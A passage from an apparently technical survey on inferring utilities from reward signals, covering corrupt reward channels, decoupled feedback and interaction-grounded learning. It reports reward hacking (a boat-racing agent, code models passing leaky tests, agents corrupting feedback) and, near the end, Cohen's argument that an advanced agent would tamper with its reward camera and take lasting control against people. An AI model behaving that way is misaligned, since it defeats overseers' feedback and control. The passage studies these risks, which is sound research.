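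$$C(u \mid s,r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C(u)}{\sum_{u':\,u'(s)=r} C(u')} & \text{if } u(s)=r,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each reading eliminates the candidates that predicted a different number and raises the probabilities of the rest proportionally. A second reading in the same state gives no new information.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, using the beliefs it will have after receiving the reward. Without further constraints, it behaves just as a reward maximiser would. After a reward of $r$ in state $s$, every surviving candidate utility function assigns $s$ a utility of $r$, so expected utility equals expected reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take, to remove the incentive to tamper with its sensor. Their results cover a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer sequences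 to future work.

Bayes' rule also works when the evidence $r$ is not a number. If $r$ is an action the principal takes, and a behavioural model supplies $C(r \mid s,u)$, the problem becomes IRL. If $r is instead an action she recommends to the agent, and everything else stays the same, the problem becomes a form of apprenticeship learning.

No action in the two rooms could shift the odds between "dishes" and "running costs", but one faithful reward is enough to show which is correct. If the sensor is faulty, however, rewards are more dangerous evidence than actions, because a single false reading can permanently rule out the true utility.

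### What happens to potential shaping

Potential shaping was the main ambiguity that behaviour could not resolve. Observing a reward for every step removes it for the steps the learner takes. Skalse and colleagues prove this in one line, by noting that a single step is a trajectory whose total reward is the reward for that step. The signal also fixes the zero point and the unit, but only because the model equates the signal with the utility. If the principal reported her utility on a scale the learner didn't know, the zero point and the unit would be undetermined again.

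Suppose the learner gets only one number at the end of each episode, the discounted total. Some of the shaping ambiguity then returns. Let $R$ be the true reward function and $R'$ another that gives the same total $G$ for every possible episode from the starting state. Take any state $s$ that the agent can reach. Let $\zeta$ be a path of $n$ steps leading to it, and let $\xi$ be any continuation. The total for the episode is $G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi)$ under $R$ and $G'(\zeta) + \gamma^n G'(\xi)$ under $R'$. These are equal, so

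$$G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{G'(\zeta) - G(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on how the agent got to $s$, and the right-hand side doesn't depend on what it does next. The difference, $\Phi(s)$, can therefore depend only on $s$. It is zero at the starting state, where the path is empty.

Now suppose the continuation begins with action $a$, which leads to $s'$, and then carries on as $\xi'$. Its total is $R(s,a,s') + \gamma G(\xi')$ under the true reward, and similarly under the other. Subtracting one from the other gives $\Phi(s) = R(s,a,s') - R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s')$, or

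$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

So on every step the agent could take, the two rewards differ by potential shaping with zero potential at the start. The converse also holds, because the potentials cancel along a trajectory.

For example, suppose every episode takes the robot from the hall through the kitchen to a pantry, where it ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. The hall is worth 0. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the pantry 0, the total is 0.9. If the kitchen is worth 0.1 and the pantry 1, the total is $0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9$, so the learner can't tell which room the household cares about more. But if the robot sometimes spends an extra step in the kitchen, the total for those episodes is 1.71 under the first utility and 0.9 under the second, which lets the learner distinguish them.

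The extra step helps because the utility here depends only on the room. The shaping term for a room then can't vary with where the robot goes next, so any two rooms the robot can choose between must have the same potential. In the original house, the robot can go to either room from the hall, so both potentials must be zero and the totals determine the utility completely. Skalse and colleagues point out that in most environments, making rewards depend only on the state restricts shaping but doesn't rule it out.

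Totals for shorter recordings also help. After $n$ steps, shaping changes the total by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, so a recording that stops in the kitchen reveals the kitchen's potential. With a kitchen potential of −5, clearing and then washing gives a two-step total of −2.15 under the shaped reward and 1.9 under "dishes", a difference of $0.81 \times (-5) = -4.05$. A learner that sees the running total after every step can recover each step's reward by taking the difference between the totals after $n$ and $n+1$ steps and dividing it by $\gamma^n$. A language model that gets one score for a finished answer has no running total, so a learner that treated those scores as evidence would have as much trouble dividing them among the words as an auditor who watched only the model's behaviour.

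### States the learner never visits

Even a perfect signal in every state is direct evidence only about the states that the learner visits. Suppose the household's utility depends on which room the robot is in, the house now has a cellar, and the learner starts with four equally likely candidates:

| Candidate | Hall | Kitchen | Cellar | Prior | After reward 0 in the hall | After reward 1 in the kitchen |
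|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Kitchen or cellar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Hall only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two survivors agree about the hall and the kitchen, so further readings there can't separate them. One reading in the cellar would.

Whether the learner needs that reading depends on its options. If it can stay in the kitchen, it earns 1 at every step under both candidates, which is the maximum. But suppose it has to choose between the cellar and a faulty lift that goes to the kitchen with probability 0.7 and to the hall otherwise. The lift is worth 0.7 under both candidates. The cellar is worth 1 under "kitchen or cellar" and 0 under "kitchen only", which averages 0.5. The learner therefore takes the lift, and if the true utility is "kitchen or cellar", it gets 0.3 less on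 average than it would have in the cellar.

Actions can be better evidence than rewards here, because a choice is also evidence about the options the person turned down. Suppose the learner watches a member of the household who shares the true utility and chooses, one step at a time, between staying in the kitchen and going down to the cellar. If she follows the softmax rule with $\eta = 1$, she stays with probability 0.73 under "kitchen only" and 0.5 under "kitchen or cellar". After she has stayed ten times, without anyone having entered the cellar, the odds are about 45 to 1 in favour of "kitchen only".

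Without such evidence, the learner's conclusions about unvisited states must come from its prior. If the designer had left out "kitchen only", the same two rewards would have led the learner to conclude that the cellar was worth 1. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter suggest a class of utilities with much more structure. They write each state as a string of bits and score it by sliding a short window along the string and adding up a value for each pattern in the window. A three-bit window has only eight possible patterns, so rewards in eight well-chosen states would determine the utility of all of the roughly one million 20-bit strings. Everitt and Hutter introduced this class for a different purpose and warn that it suits only a principal who cares roughly equally about every part of the world, so it would not suit a household that cares more about its kitchen than its cellar.

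### Recovering a prior from trusted states

The designer still has to supply the prior $C(u)$. Everitt and Hutter require it to agree with the agent's predictions of reward wherever the sensor works. Many agents already have such predictions, so the designer can try to infer the prior from them. This requires a few trusted states where she is sure the sensor works, perhaps because she has run or simulated the agent there.

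In a trusted state, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total prior probability of the candidates that assign it. Suppose the designer trusts the hall and the kitchen, and the agent expects a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 in the hall and 0.5 in the kitchen. With the candidates in the order of the table, the equations are

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 0.25 \\ 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}}_{b} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{M} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} c_1 \\ c_2 \\ c_3 \\ c_4 \end{pmatrix}}_{c}.$$

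The rows stand for rewards of 0 and 1 in the hall, then 0 and 1 in the kitchen. The solution has $c_1 = c_3 = 0.25$ and $c_2 + c_4 = 0.5$. It does not determine $c_2$ and $c_4$ individually, because the second and fourth columns are identical. These columns represent "kitchen or cellar" and "kitchen only", the two candidates that the rewards could not distinguish. If the cellar is also a trusted state and the agent expects a reward of 1 there with probability 0.5, then $c_1 + c_2 = 0.5$, and all four probabilities are 0.25.

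Everitt and Hutter give a lower bound on the number of trusted states, which is the number of utilities divided by the number of reward levels. In this example the bound is two, but three states are needed. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so with two reward levels, each new state adds only one independent equation. Their own experiment had seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten utilities built from constants, straight lines and sine waves. One state could supply at most seven independent equations for ten unknowns, but two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior exactly.

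The equations may also have no acceptable solution. If the agent expected a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in the hall and 0.7 in the kitchen, $c_1$ would have to be −0.3, since no candidate on the list gives both rooms a utility of 1. Everitt and Hutter offer a least-squares fit for cases without an exact solution, but leave open how good an approximation the agent would need. A designer who finds a negative probability can at least tell that the true utility may be missing from her list.

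### Noise and bias

So far we have assumed an exact signal, but the learner can also use a noisy one. Suppose the camera adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the true utility. After the robot clears the dishes, a reading of 1 no longer eliminates "running costs", under which the true value is −1, but it favours "dishes" by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Ten readings that average 1 favour it by $e^{20}$, or almost half a billion. With noise, the learner needs more readings, but it can eventually distinguish the same utilities as it could with an exact signal.

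De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which even a learner that never applies Bayes' rule will get the right answer. He supposes that a hidden parameter $\theta^*$ fixes the true utility $u_{\theta^*}$ of each step, which he calls basic value, and that the learner receives a signal $o$ after the step. The signal must be right on average, whatever step the learner has just taken:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s').$$

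The learner can then use temporal-difference learning as if the signal were an ordinary reward. After each step, it moves its estimate $V(s)$ a small way towards $o + \gamma V(s')$. Errors in the signal raise the estimate as often as they lower it, by amounts proportional to their size, so they average out. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state, the estimates converge to the true values.

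His example of failure is a learner whose true utility is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose a salad is worth 1 and a doughnut 0, but the signal averages 0.2 for salads and 0.8 for doughnuts. After a thousand meals, the learner's estimates will be close to 0.2 and 0.8, and it will be very sure that it should eat doughnuts. A Bayesian learner that assumed an unbiased signal would reach the same conclusion. To do better, it would need an observation model that includes sugar as a separate cause of the signal, or another kind of evidence. De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

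Some biases do not harm behaviour, however. Suppose the signal averages $u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so its bias is a potential-shaping term. The learner will misjudge how good almost every step is but still choose the best action, even if someone rearranges the house, provided the signal has the same bias there. The sugar signal's bias does not have this form, because it adds a bonus for each doughnut and no later step cancels it.

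## When the reward signal may be false

Some sensors are wrong in the same way every time. Suppose steam fogs the camera above the sink whenever the hot tap runs, and a fogged camera outputs 1 whatever the dishes look like. More readings while the hot tap is running don't help, because they will all be 1.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such errors with a corrupt reward MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function $C_s$ for each state. In state $s$, the learner receives

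$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s)).$$

Where the sensor works, $C_s(r) = r$. At the hot tap, $C_s(r) = 1$ for every $r$. The learner knows its current state but not $R$ or $C$. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets over $t$ steps than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments it might be in.

In one example, an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game went round in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than a winning run would have.

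The test suites used to train language models to write code have persistent errors of this kind. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding some models with about three tests per task and others with about a hundred different tests. A wrong program that passes the short suite once will pass it every time. In the main model, nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the longer suite were wrong, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. But after 400 training steps, the models trained on the short suite were only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks than those trained on the longer one, and they produced such programs no more often than at the start. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

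### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Take any $R$ and $C$, and define $R^-(s) = 1 - R(s)$ and $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. This pair is possible too, since every function is.
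2. The learner receives the same signal in both environments, because $C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s(1-(1-R(s))) = C_s(R(s))$.
3. A policy can respond only to what the learner observes, so it visits the same states with the same probabilities in both. Each visit earns $R(s)$ in one environment and $1-R(s)$ in the other. If the expected total over $t$ steps is $G$ in the first, it is $t-G$ in the second.
4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in the first environment. The highest total in the second is then $t-m$. The policy's regret is $M-G$ in the first and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$ in the second.
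5. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choosing the environment with the largest $M-m$, which is the largest regret that any policy can have, completes the proof.

"Dishes" and "idling" are a mirror pair. Suppose a camera outputs 1 when the robot clears and washes dishes, and 0 otherwise. Its signal is faithful if the household wants clean dishes and inverted if the household wants an idle robot. As before, the robot can't be sure of getting more than half the available reward.

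### The parallel with unknown planners

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational people has the same structure:

| | Behaviour | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Policy $\pi$ | Observed reward $\hat R$ |
| Unknown map | Planner $p$ | Corruption function $C$ |
| Link to the objective | $p(R) = \pi$ | $C_s(R(s)) = \hat R(s)$ |
| Mirror image | $-p$ with $-R$ | $C^-$ with $1-R$ |
| Map that fits any objective | Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | Returns $\hat R(s)$ whatever the reward |

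In both cases, reversing the objective and the map together leaves the data unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the resemblance. They treat a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the optimal policy and borrow the theorem above.

The parallel is limited because a corruption function is easier to narrow down than a planner. A corruption function has a natural default, which is to leave the reward unchanged, and an engineer can check whether it does so in a particular state by comparing the camera's output with the dishes. A planner has no such default because it turns rewards into actions. The nearest equivalent is perfect rationality, but people aren't perfectly rational, and deciding which of their actions are mistakes requires a judgement about what is rational.

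Preferring simple explanations also helps more with signals than with behaviour. The simplest explanation of a signal is that it is correct, which is true when the camera producing it works but not when the camera is fogged. The simplest explanations of behaviour include planners that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

Knowing the exact map from rewards to observations also helps a learner infer more about the true reward from signals than from behaviour. An observer who knows the planner still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. But a learner that knows $C_s$ can infer the true reward of each state it visits, unless several true rewards produce the same signal there, as they do at the hot tap.

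### Better than chance

A modest assumption is that the signal is right more often than chance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study what this is worth in training language models. They consider a checker that accepts or rejects answers, and define

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right answer}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong answer}).$$

The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In Rad and colleagues' model of this method, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if $J$ is positive and grows towards one if $J$ is negative. At $J = 0$, the share does not change systematically. In their experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise, the direction of change also switched at $J = 0$.

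Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so $J = 0.6$. If we swap the labels "right" and "wrong", $J$ becomes −0.6, but every answer still gets the same reward. We therefore can't infer the sign of $J$ from the rewards, so the assumption that it is positive has to come from somewhere else.

According to Rad and colleagues, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up when $J$ is positive. This holds for random errors. But if the tests accept a particular wrong program every time, that program earns as much reward as a right one, however good the tests are on average.

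### Few false states, large losses

Corruption functions act on one state at a time, so it makes sense to limit how many states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers may have made some states trustworthy, and that at most $q$ of the other $n$ states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are common, in the sense that for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the untrusted states have a true reward below $\delta$.

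Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that uses it only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. As long as $q$ is at least 2, they can construct a set of environments, all satisfying these assumptions, in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, which is nearly the maximum.

Suppose there are five untrusted rooms, with readings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the learner can go straight to any of them. It visits them all, updates its beliefs and settles on the room that reads 1. But the true reward of that room could be 0.2, and the true reward of the room that reads 0.2 could be 1. The learner would then lose 0.8 at every step because of two false readings, and it would have seen the same numbers if all five readings were true. With 100 rooms and readings from 0.01 to 1, two false readings could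 make it lose 0.99 per step.

A learner that distrusts perfect scores might instead choose the room with a reading of 0.8, but that reading could be the false one. The proof requires only that the learner's prior makes it prefer one room to all the others once it has seen every reading, as almost all priors do. Trusted states don't help, because in the proof they all have the lowest reward, and correct readings there are no evidence about the other rooms.

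This is a worst case, and the evidence-based agent does as well as possible on average if its prior describes the sensor's faults correctly. The agent that maximises observed reward is at greater risk in practice, because it always prefers a false reading of 1 to a correct reading of 0.9. To avoid the same mistake, the evidence-based agent needs some idea of which readings to doubt. It can't learn this from the readings alone, because each room gives only one.

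Choosing at random among the states that look good reduces the damage. This is a form of quantilisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor. Their agent visits every state and then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. If there are $N$ states in all, its average true reward per step is at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

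The first factor is the least an honest state in this group can be worth, and the second is a lower bound on the chance of picking an honest one. The best choice is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, which limits the regret per step to $1 - (1-\sqrt{q/N})^2$. With two corrupt states in 100, this limit is 0.26 instead of 0.99.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on that tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, an agent that used $\delta = 0.8$ averaged 0.77. With only one good tile, it averaged 0.05 because it had few tiles with accurate rewards to choose from.

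### Evidence about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner gets evidence about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the sensor is faulty there, the learner has no other reading to check it against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, where a learner in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$. Some states may be impossible to observe from $s$. In this setting, a state is corrupt if the learner may receive false reports while in it, whichever state the reports are about.

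Suppose the hall and the kitchen are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The true rewards are 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, and all the reports happen to be correct:

| Feedback | Received in the hall | Received in the kitchen | Possible true rewards (hall, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hall 0 | Kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |

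With ordinary feedback, both rooms would be worth 0 if only the kitchen's reading were false, and 1 if only the hall's were. The learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be false. With decoupled feedback, every alternative to (0, 1) would require false reports in both rooms.

Here the learner was lucky that the reports agreed. If it had heard in the hall that the kitchen was worth 1, and in the kitchen that it was worth 0, it couldn't have known which report to believe. Everitt and colleagues give a condition that works whatever the reports are. When at most $q$ states are corrupt, the learner can find the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from a trusted state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ of the reports are false, so more than $q$ are true. The true ones all agree, so the learner can go by the majority.

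Under this condition, the evidence-based agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run if the agent can reach every state from every other. The time needed to learn the rewards is finite, but the proof's upper bound on it is about 42 trillion steps for 100 states, two actions and at most ten expected steps between any two states. The proof assumes that the agent explores at random, so one that explores more purposefully could learn much faster.

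Everitt and colleagues think two proposals could satisfy the condition in practice. In one, a supervisor carefully evaluates situations while the agent is back in a trusted laboratory. In the other, the agent learns values from stories, which can describe any situation and be heard in many places. Cooperative IRL is a borderline case, because a person's action is mainly evidence about states she can reach soon. In one of their examples, there are two rooms, and whenever a robot is in one of them, it sees the person trying to stay there. She may like the room, or she may be trying to leave and the robot's view may be distorted there. The robot gets no evidence either way from the other room.

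Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a version for neural networks. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person how much she approves of the other, $k$. Her score $d(s,k)$ should take the long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't have to plan ahead. Suppose the next state $s'$ adds an error $c_{s'}$ to whatever score she gives. The expected update to the policy is then

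$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update in ordinary training. The error therefore has no effect on average.

For example, suppose she gives washing a score of 1 and switching on a lamp a score of 0, but the lamp interferes with the radio link and adds 10 to every score. An ordinary agent gets 10 for switching on the lamp and 1 for washing, so it learns to switch on the lamp. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 is equally likely to be added to the answer to a question about washing or one about the lamp, so washing still scores 1 higher on average. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to corrupt their feedback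 and the decoupled ones did not. Their proof doesn't cover errors that depend on which action the question is about.

### Errors that all observers share

Taking a majority works only if most reports are true. If every state is corrupt in a consistent way, the reports agree and the learner has no sign that anything is wrong. For example, a supervisor who overrates tidy-looking kitchens will do so wherever the robot asks her.

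In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured such shared errors in nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared each answer with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A majority vote among nine models can correct up to four wrong answers on an item, so it could not correct these.

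If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single model, although independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

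The theorem also assumes that the learner always knows which state it is in and that the corruption in each state never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open the cases where these assumptions fail.

### Feedback of unknown meaning

The learner may not even know which signals are good. A new robot, for example, might not know whether its owner's whistle means approval or annoyance. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) study a learner that sees a situation, takes an action and receives feedback $y$, which could be a gesture or a brain scan. A reward of 0 or 1, which the learner never sees, determines how likely each kind of feedback is. The learner has to work out both what the feedback means and how to act.

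Their main assumption is that, once the reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action. The map from reward to feedback is unknown, as in a corrupt reward MDP, but it is the same everywhere. Let $\psi(y)$ be the learner's guess, between 0 and 1, at the reward behind feedback $y$, and let $V(\pi)$ be the true average reward of policy $\pi$. If $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ are the average guesses when the reward is really 1 and really 0, the average guess under $\pi$ is

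$$V(\pi)\,\psi_1 + (1-V(\pi))\,\psi_0.$$

Subtracting the same expression for a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that is known to be poor gives

$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

The learner looks for the policy and the interpretation that together maximize this product. A product of two negative numbers is also positive, so the learner could interpret all the feedback as its opposite and adopt the worst policy, which is the mirror image again.

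A robot can work out which of two signals means approval if it assumes that random actions are usually wrong. Suppose it has to put each dish in the correct one of ten cupboards, and its owner whistles when it chooses correctly and hums when it doesn't. Acting at random, the robot hears a whistle 10 per cent of the time. If it takes whistling as approval, it can raise its apparent success from 10 to 100 per cent, a gain of 90 percentage points. If it takes humming as approval, it can go only from 90 to 100 per cent, a gain of 10 points. The correct reading gives the larger gain, so the robot adopts it. With two cupboards, both readings would give a gain of 50 points, and the robot couldn't choose between them.

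The robot can't rely on the rarer signal meaning approval, because all the signals may be equally common. Suppose the feedback is a picture of a digit. In one household, a 3 means right and any other digit, chosen at random, means wrong, while in another household a 7 means right. If the robot acts at random and is right one time in ten, it sees every digit equally often in both households. It can tell the households apart only by finding out which digit it can reliably produce by choosing its actions well.

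Xie and colleagues tested the method on recognising handwritten digits, with one kind of picture as feedback for right answers and another for wrong ones. The method reached 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 86 per cent for a learner that was given the reward itself and 91 per cent for one given the correct labels.

A later paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), allows the meaning of the feedback to depend on the action. For instance, a brain scan may reflect both the number on a screen and the person's reaction to it. The learner then interprets the feedback for each action separately, and each interpretation could be backwards. To correct this, for each action it needs a baseline policy whose results with that action are known to be clearly bad, or known to be clearly good.

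*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lets the meaning of feedback depend on the situation, so one person can whistle in approval and another in annoyance. The learner acts at random, then tries to guess its own action from the situation and the feedback. If only one cupboard in ten is right, feedback that means "right" identifies the cupboard with certainty, while feedback that means "wrong" leaves nine possibilities. Feedback that makes the action easy to guess must therefore mean "right". This method requires the average expected reward across the actions to be below one half in every situation, and at least one action to be good enough to stand out.

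*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps, where the feedback comes at the end. Some final states may have the same expected reward whatever the agent does, as when a conversation has gone so badly that every reply is equally poor. Feedback in these states can't show whether that reward is high or low, so the learner has no basis for steering towards or away from them. The designer has to supply the reward, for example by setting it to 0 when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know".

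## What the reward signal is about

The signals in the last section were sometimes false, or came in a code the learner had to work out, but even a signal that has always been correct can leave open what it measures. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and an agent receives the result as its reward.

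As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the reward equals both the number on the box and the number the camera reads. "The display is what matters" and "the camera's reading is what matters" therefore fit all the past data equally well. Making the box magic sets aside the separate problem of how anyone could measure the state of the world.

Michael Cohen goes through the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. It has six premises:

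1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some plan would give it lasting control of the signal.
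6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

An agent that meets premises 1 to 4 will run an experiment, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Premises 5 and 6 make the outcome dangerous. If the agent concludes that only the camera's reading counts, its best plan is to make sure nobody can ever interfere with the camera. Cohen thinks it would keep using energy for tiny gains in security, such as cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

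### What covering the camera shows

Suppose the box shows 0.3, the paper shows 0.9, and the agent receives 0.9. If the agent aims to maximise the number it receives, this result rules out the box hypothesis, which predicted 0.3. Cohen accordingly says that the test falsifies that hypothesis. The agent could then find out whether the camera matters or only the wire behind it.

An agent that treats the reward as evidence about a utility learns much less. It may believe that the number on the box is what matters, and that the camera reports whatever is in front of it. In that case it expected to receive 0.9 too. Suppose it starts with three hypotheses:

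| Hypothesis | Utility with the paper in place | Predicted signal | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box matters, and the signal always equals its number | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The box matters, and the camera reports whatever it sees | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The camera's reading matters | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The experiment rules out only the hypothesis that the signal can never depart from the box. The odds between the other two hypotheses remain 3 to 2, and more covering and uncovering won't change them, because both hypotheses predict the same signal in every situation. Everitt and Hutter's simplest observation model, in which the reward always equals the utility, excludes the hypothesis in the middle row. An agent that relied on this model would conclude that the box didn't matter after a single test with a sheet of paper.

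Cohen and colleagues write that any agent whose observations inform it about its goal "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". This applies to both kinds of agent, but the consequences differ. The reward maximiser can refute the box hypothesis but not the camera hypothesis, so it settles on the camera hypothesis. The utility seeker can't refute either, so its view depends on its prior.

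Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on the agent's options, as with the ambiguities of IRL. Suppose the agent with the posterior in the table can raise the number on the box to 0.8 by honest work, which is worth 0.8 under both surviving hypotheses. It could instead tape a paper with a 1 on it over the camera and leave the box at 0.3, which is worth $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.58$ on average, so it chooses the honest work. If honest work could raise the box only to 0.5, it would choose the paper. A reward maximiser would choose the paper in both cases.

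### Actions are messages too

Cohen and colleagues discuss IRL, which learns from behaviour instead of rewards, as one of several proposed remedies, and have concerns about it. A person's actions, like rewards, reach the learner through some physical channel. Suppose a camera records a woman washing the dishes. She probably wants clean dishes, but her washing also reliably causes a recording of someone washing to appear in the learner's memory, and the learner could take that to be her purpose. It would then act to keep such recordings coming, whatever happened to the dishes.

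In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen concedes that an agent might find this hypothesis easier to dismiss in advance than the one about rewards. That seems right for most behaviour, since people washed dishes long before machines recorded them. It is less clear for cooperative IRL, where the person makes one paperclip and one staple partly because of what the robot will infer. She does aim to give the learner evidence, though only as a means to an end.

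### Can prior knowledge settle it?

Even if no observation can separate the two hypotheses, a strong enough prior could. Cohen thinks it would for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory in which the program runs on a computer on Earth and gets its reward when that computer records a win. The program also has almost no way to test the difference by moving its pieces. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job already has most of what it needs to describe the camera hypothesis, so that hypothesis adds little complexity.

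A prior that favours the box protects less well if the agent is patient. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of the camera hypothesis, $G$ the extra reward the agent would get over its whole future from finding out that it was true, and $c$ the cost of a test. The test is worth running if

$$\varepsilon G > c.$$

Cohen imagines an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times as likely as the other and cares only about its next five rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, $G$ is at most 5, so the test is worth at most five billionths of a unit of reward. But if an agent with the same opinion about the camera cares equally about the next trillion steps and could gain 0.2 on each, $G$ is 200 billion and the test is worth 200 units.

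The magic box also makes the intended hypothesis look simpler than it would be in practice. "The number on that display" is about as short a description as "the number in the camera image". Without the box, the intended hypothesis would have to describe what makes the world good, or at least what the household wants, and the camera hypothesis might well be shorter. A preference for simpler hypotheses could then lead to the wrong one, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for human behaviour.

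One of Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that if people press a button to mark the false readings, the camera hypothesis needs only a small amendment, which is that the camera's reading matters only when nobody is pressing the button. He thought that enough complications like this might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he hoped someone would investigate that possibility. The agent would then favor the box hypothesis because it is simpler, though it would still have no evidence against the camera hypothesis.

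A designer who writes the prior herself can leave the camera hypothesis out. This is possible for an agent like Everitt and Hutter's, whose program contains an explicit list of utilities, but nobody writes such a list for a neural network.

### Agents that never ask

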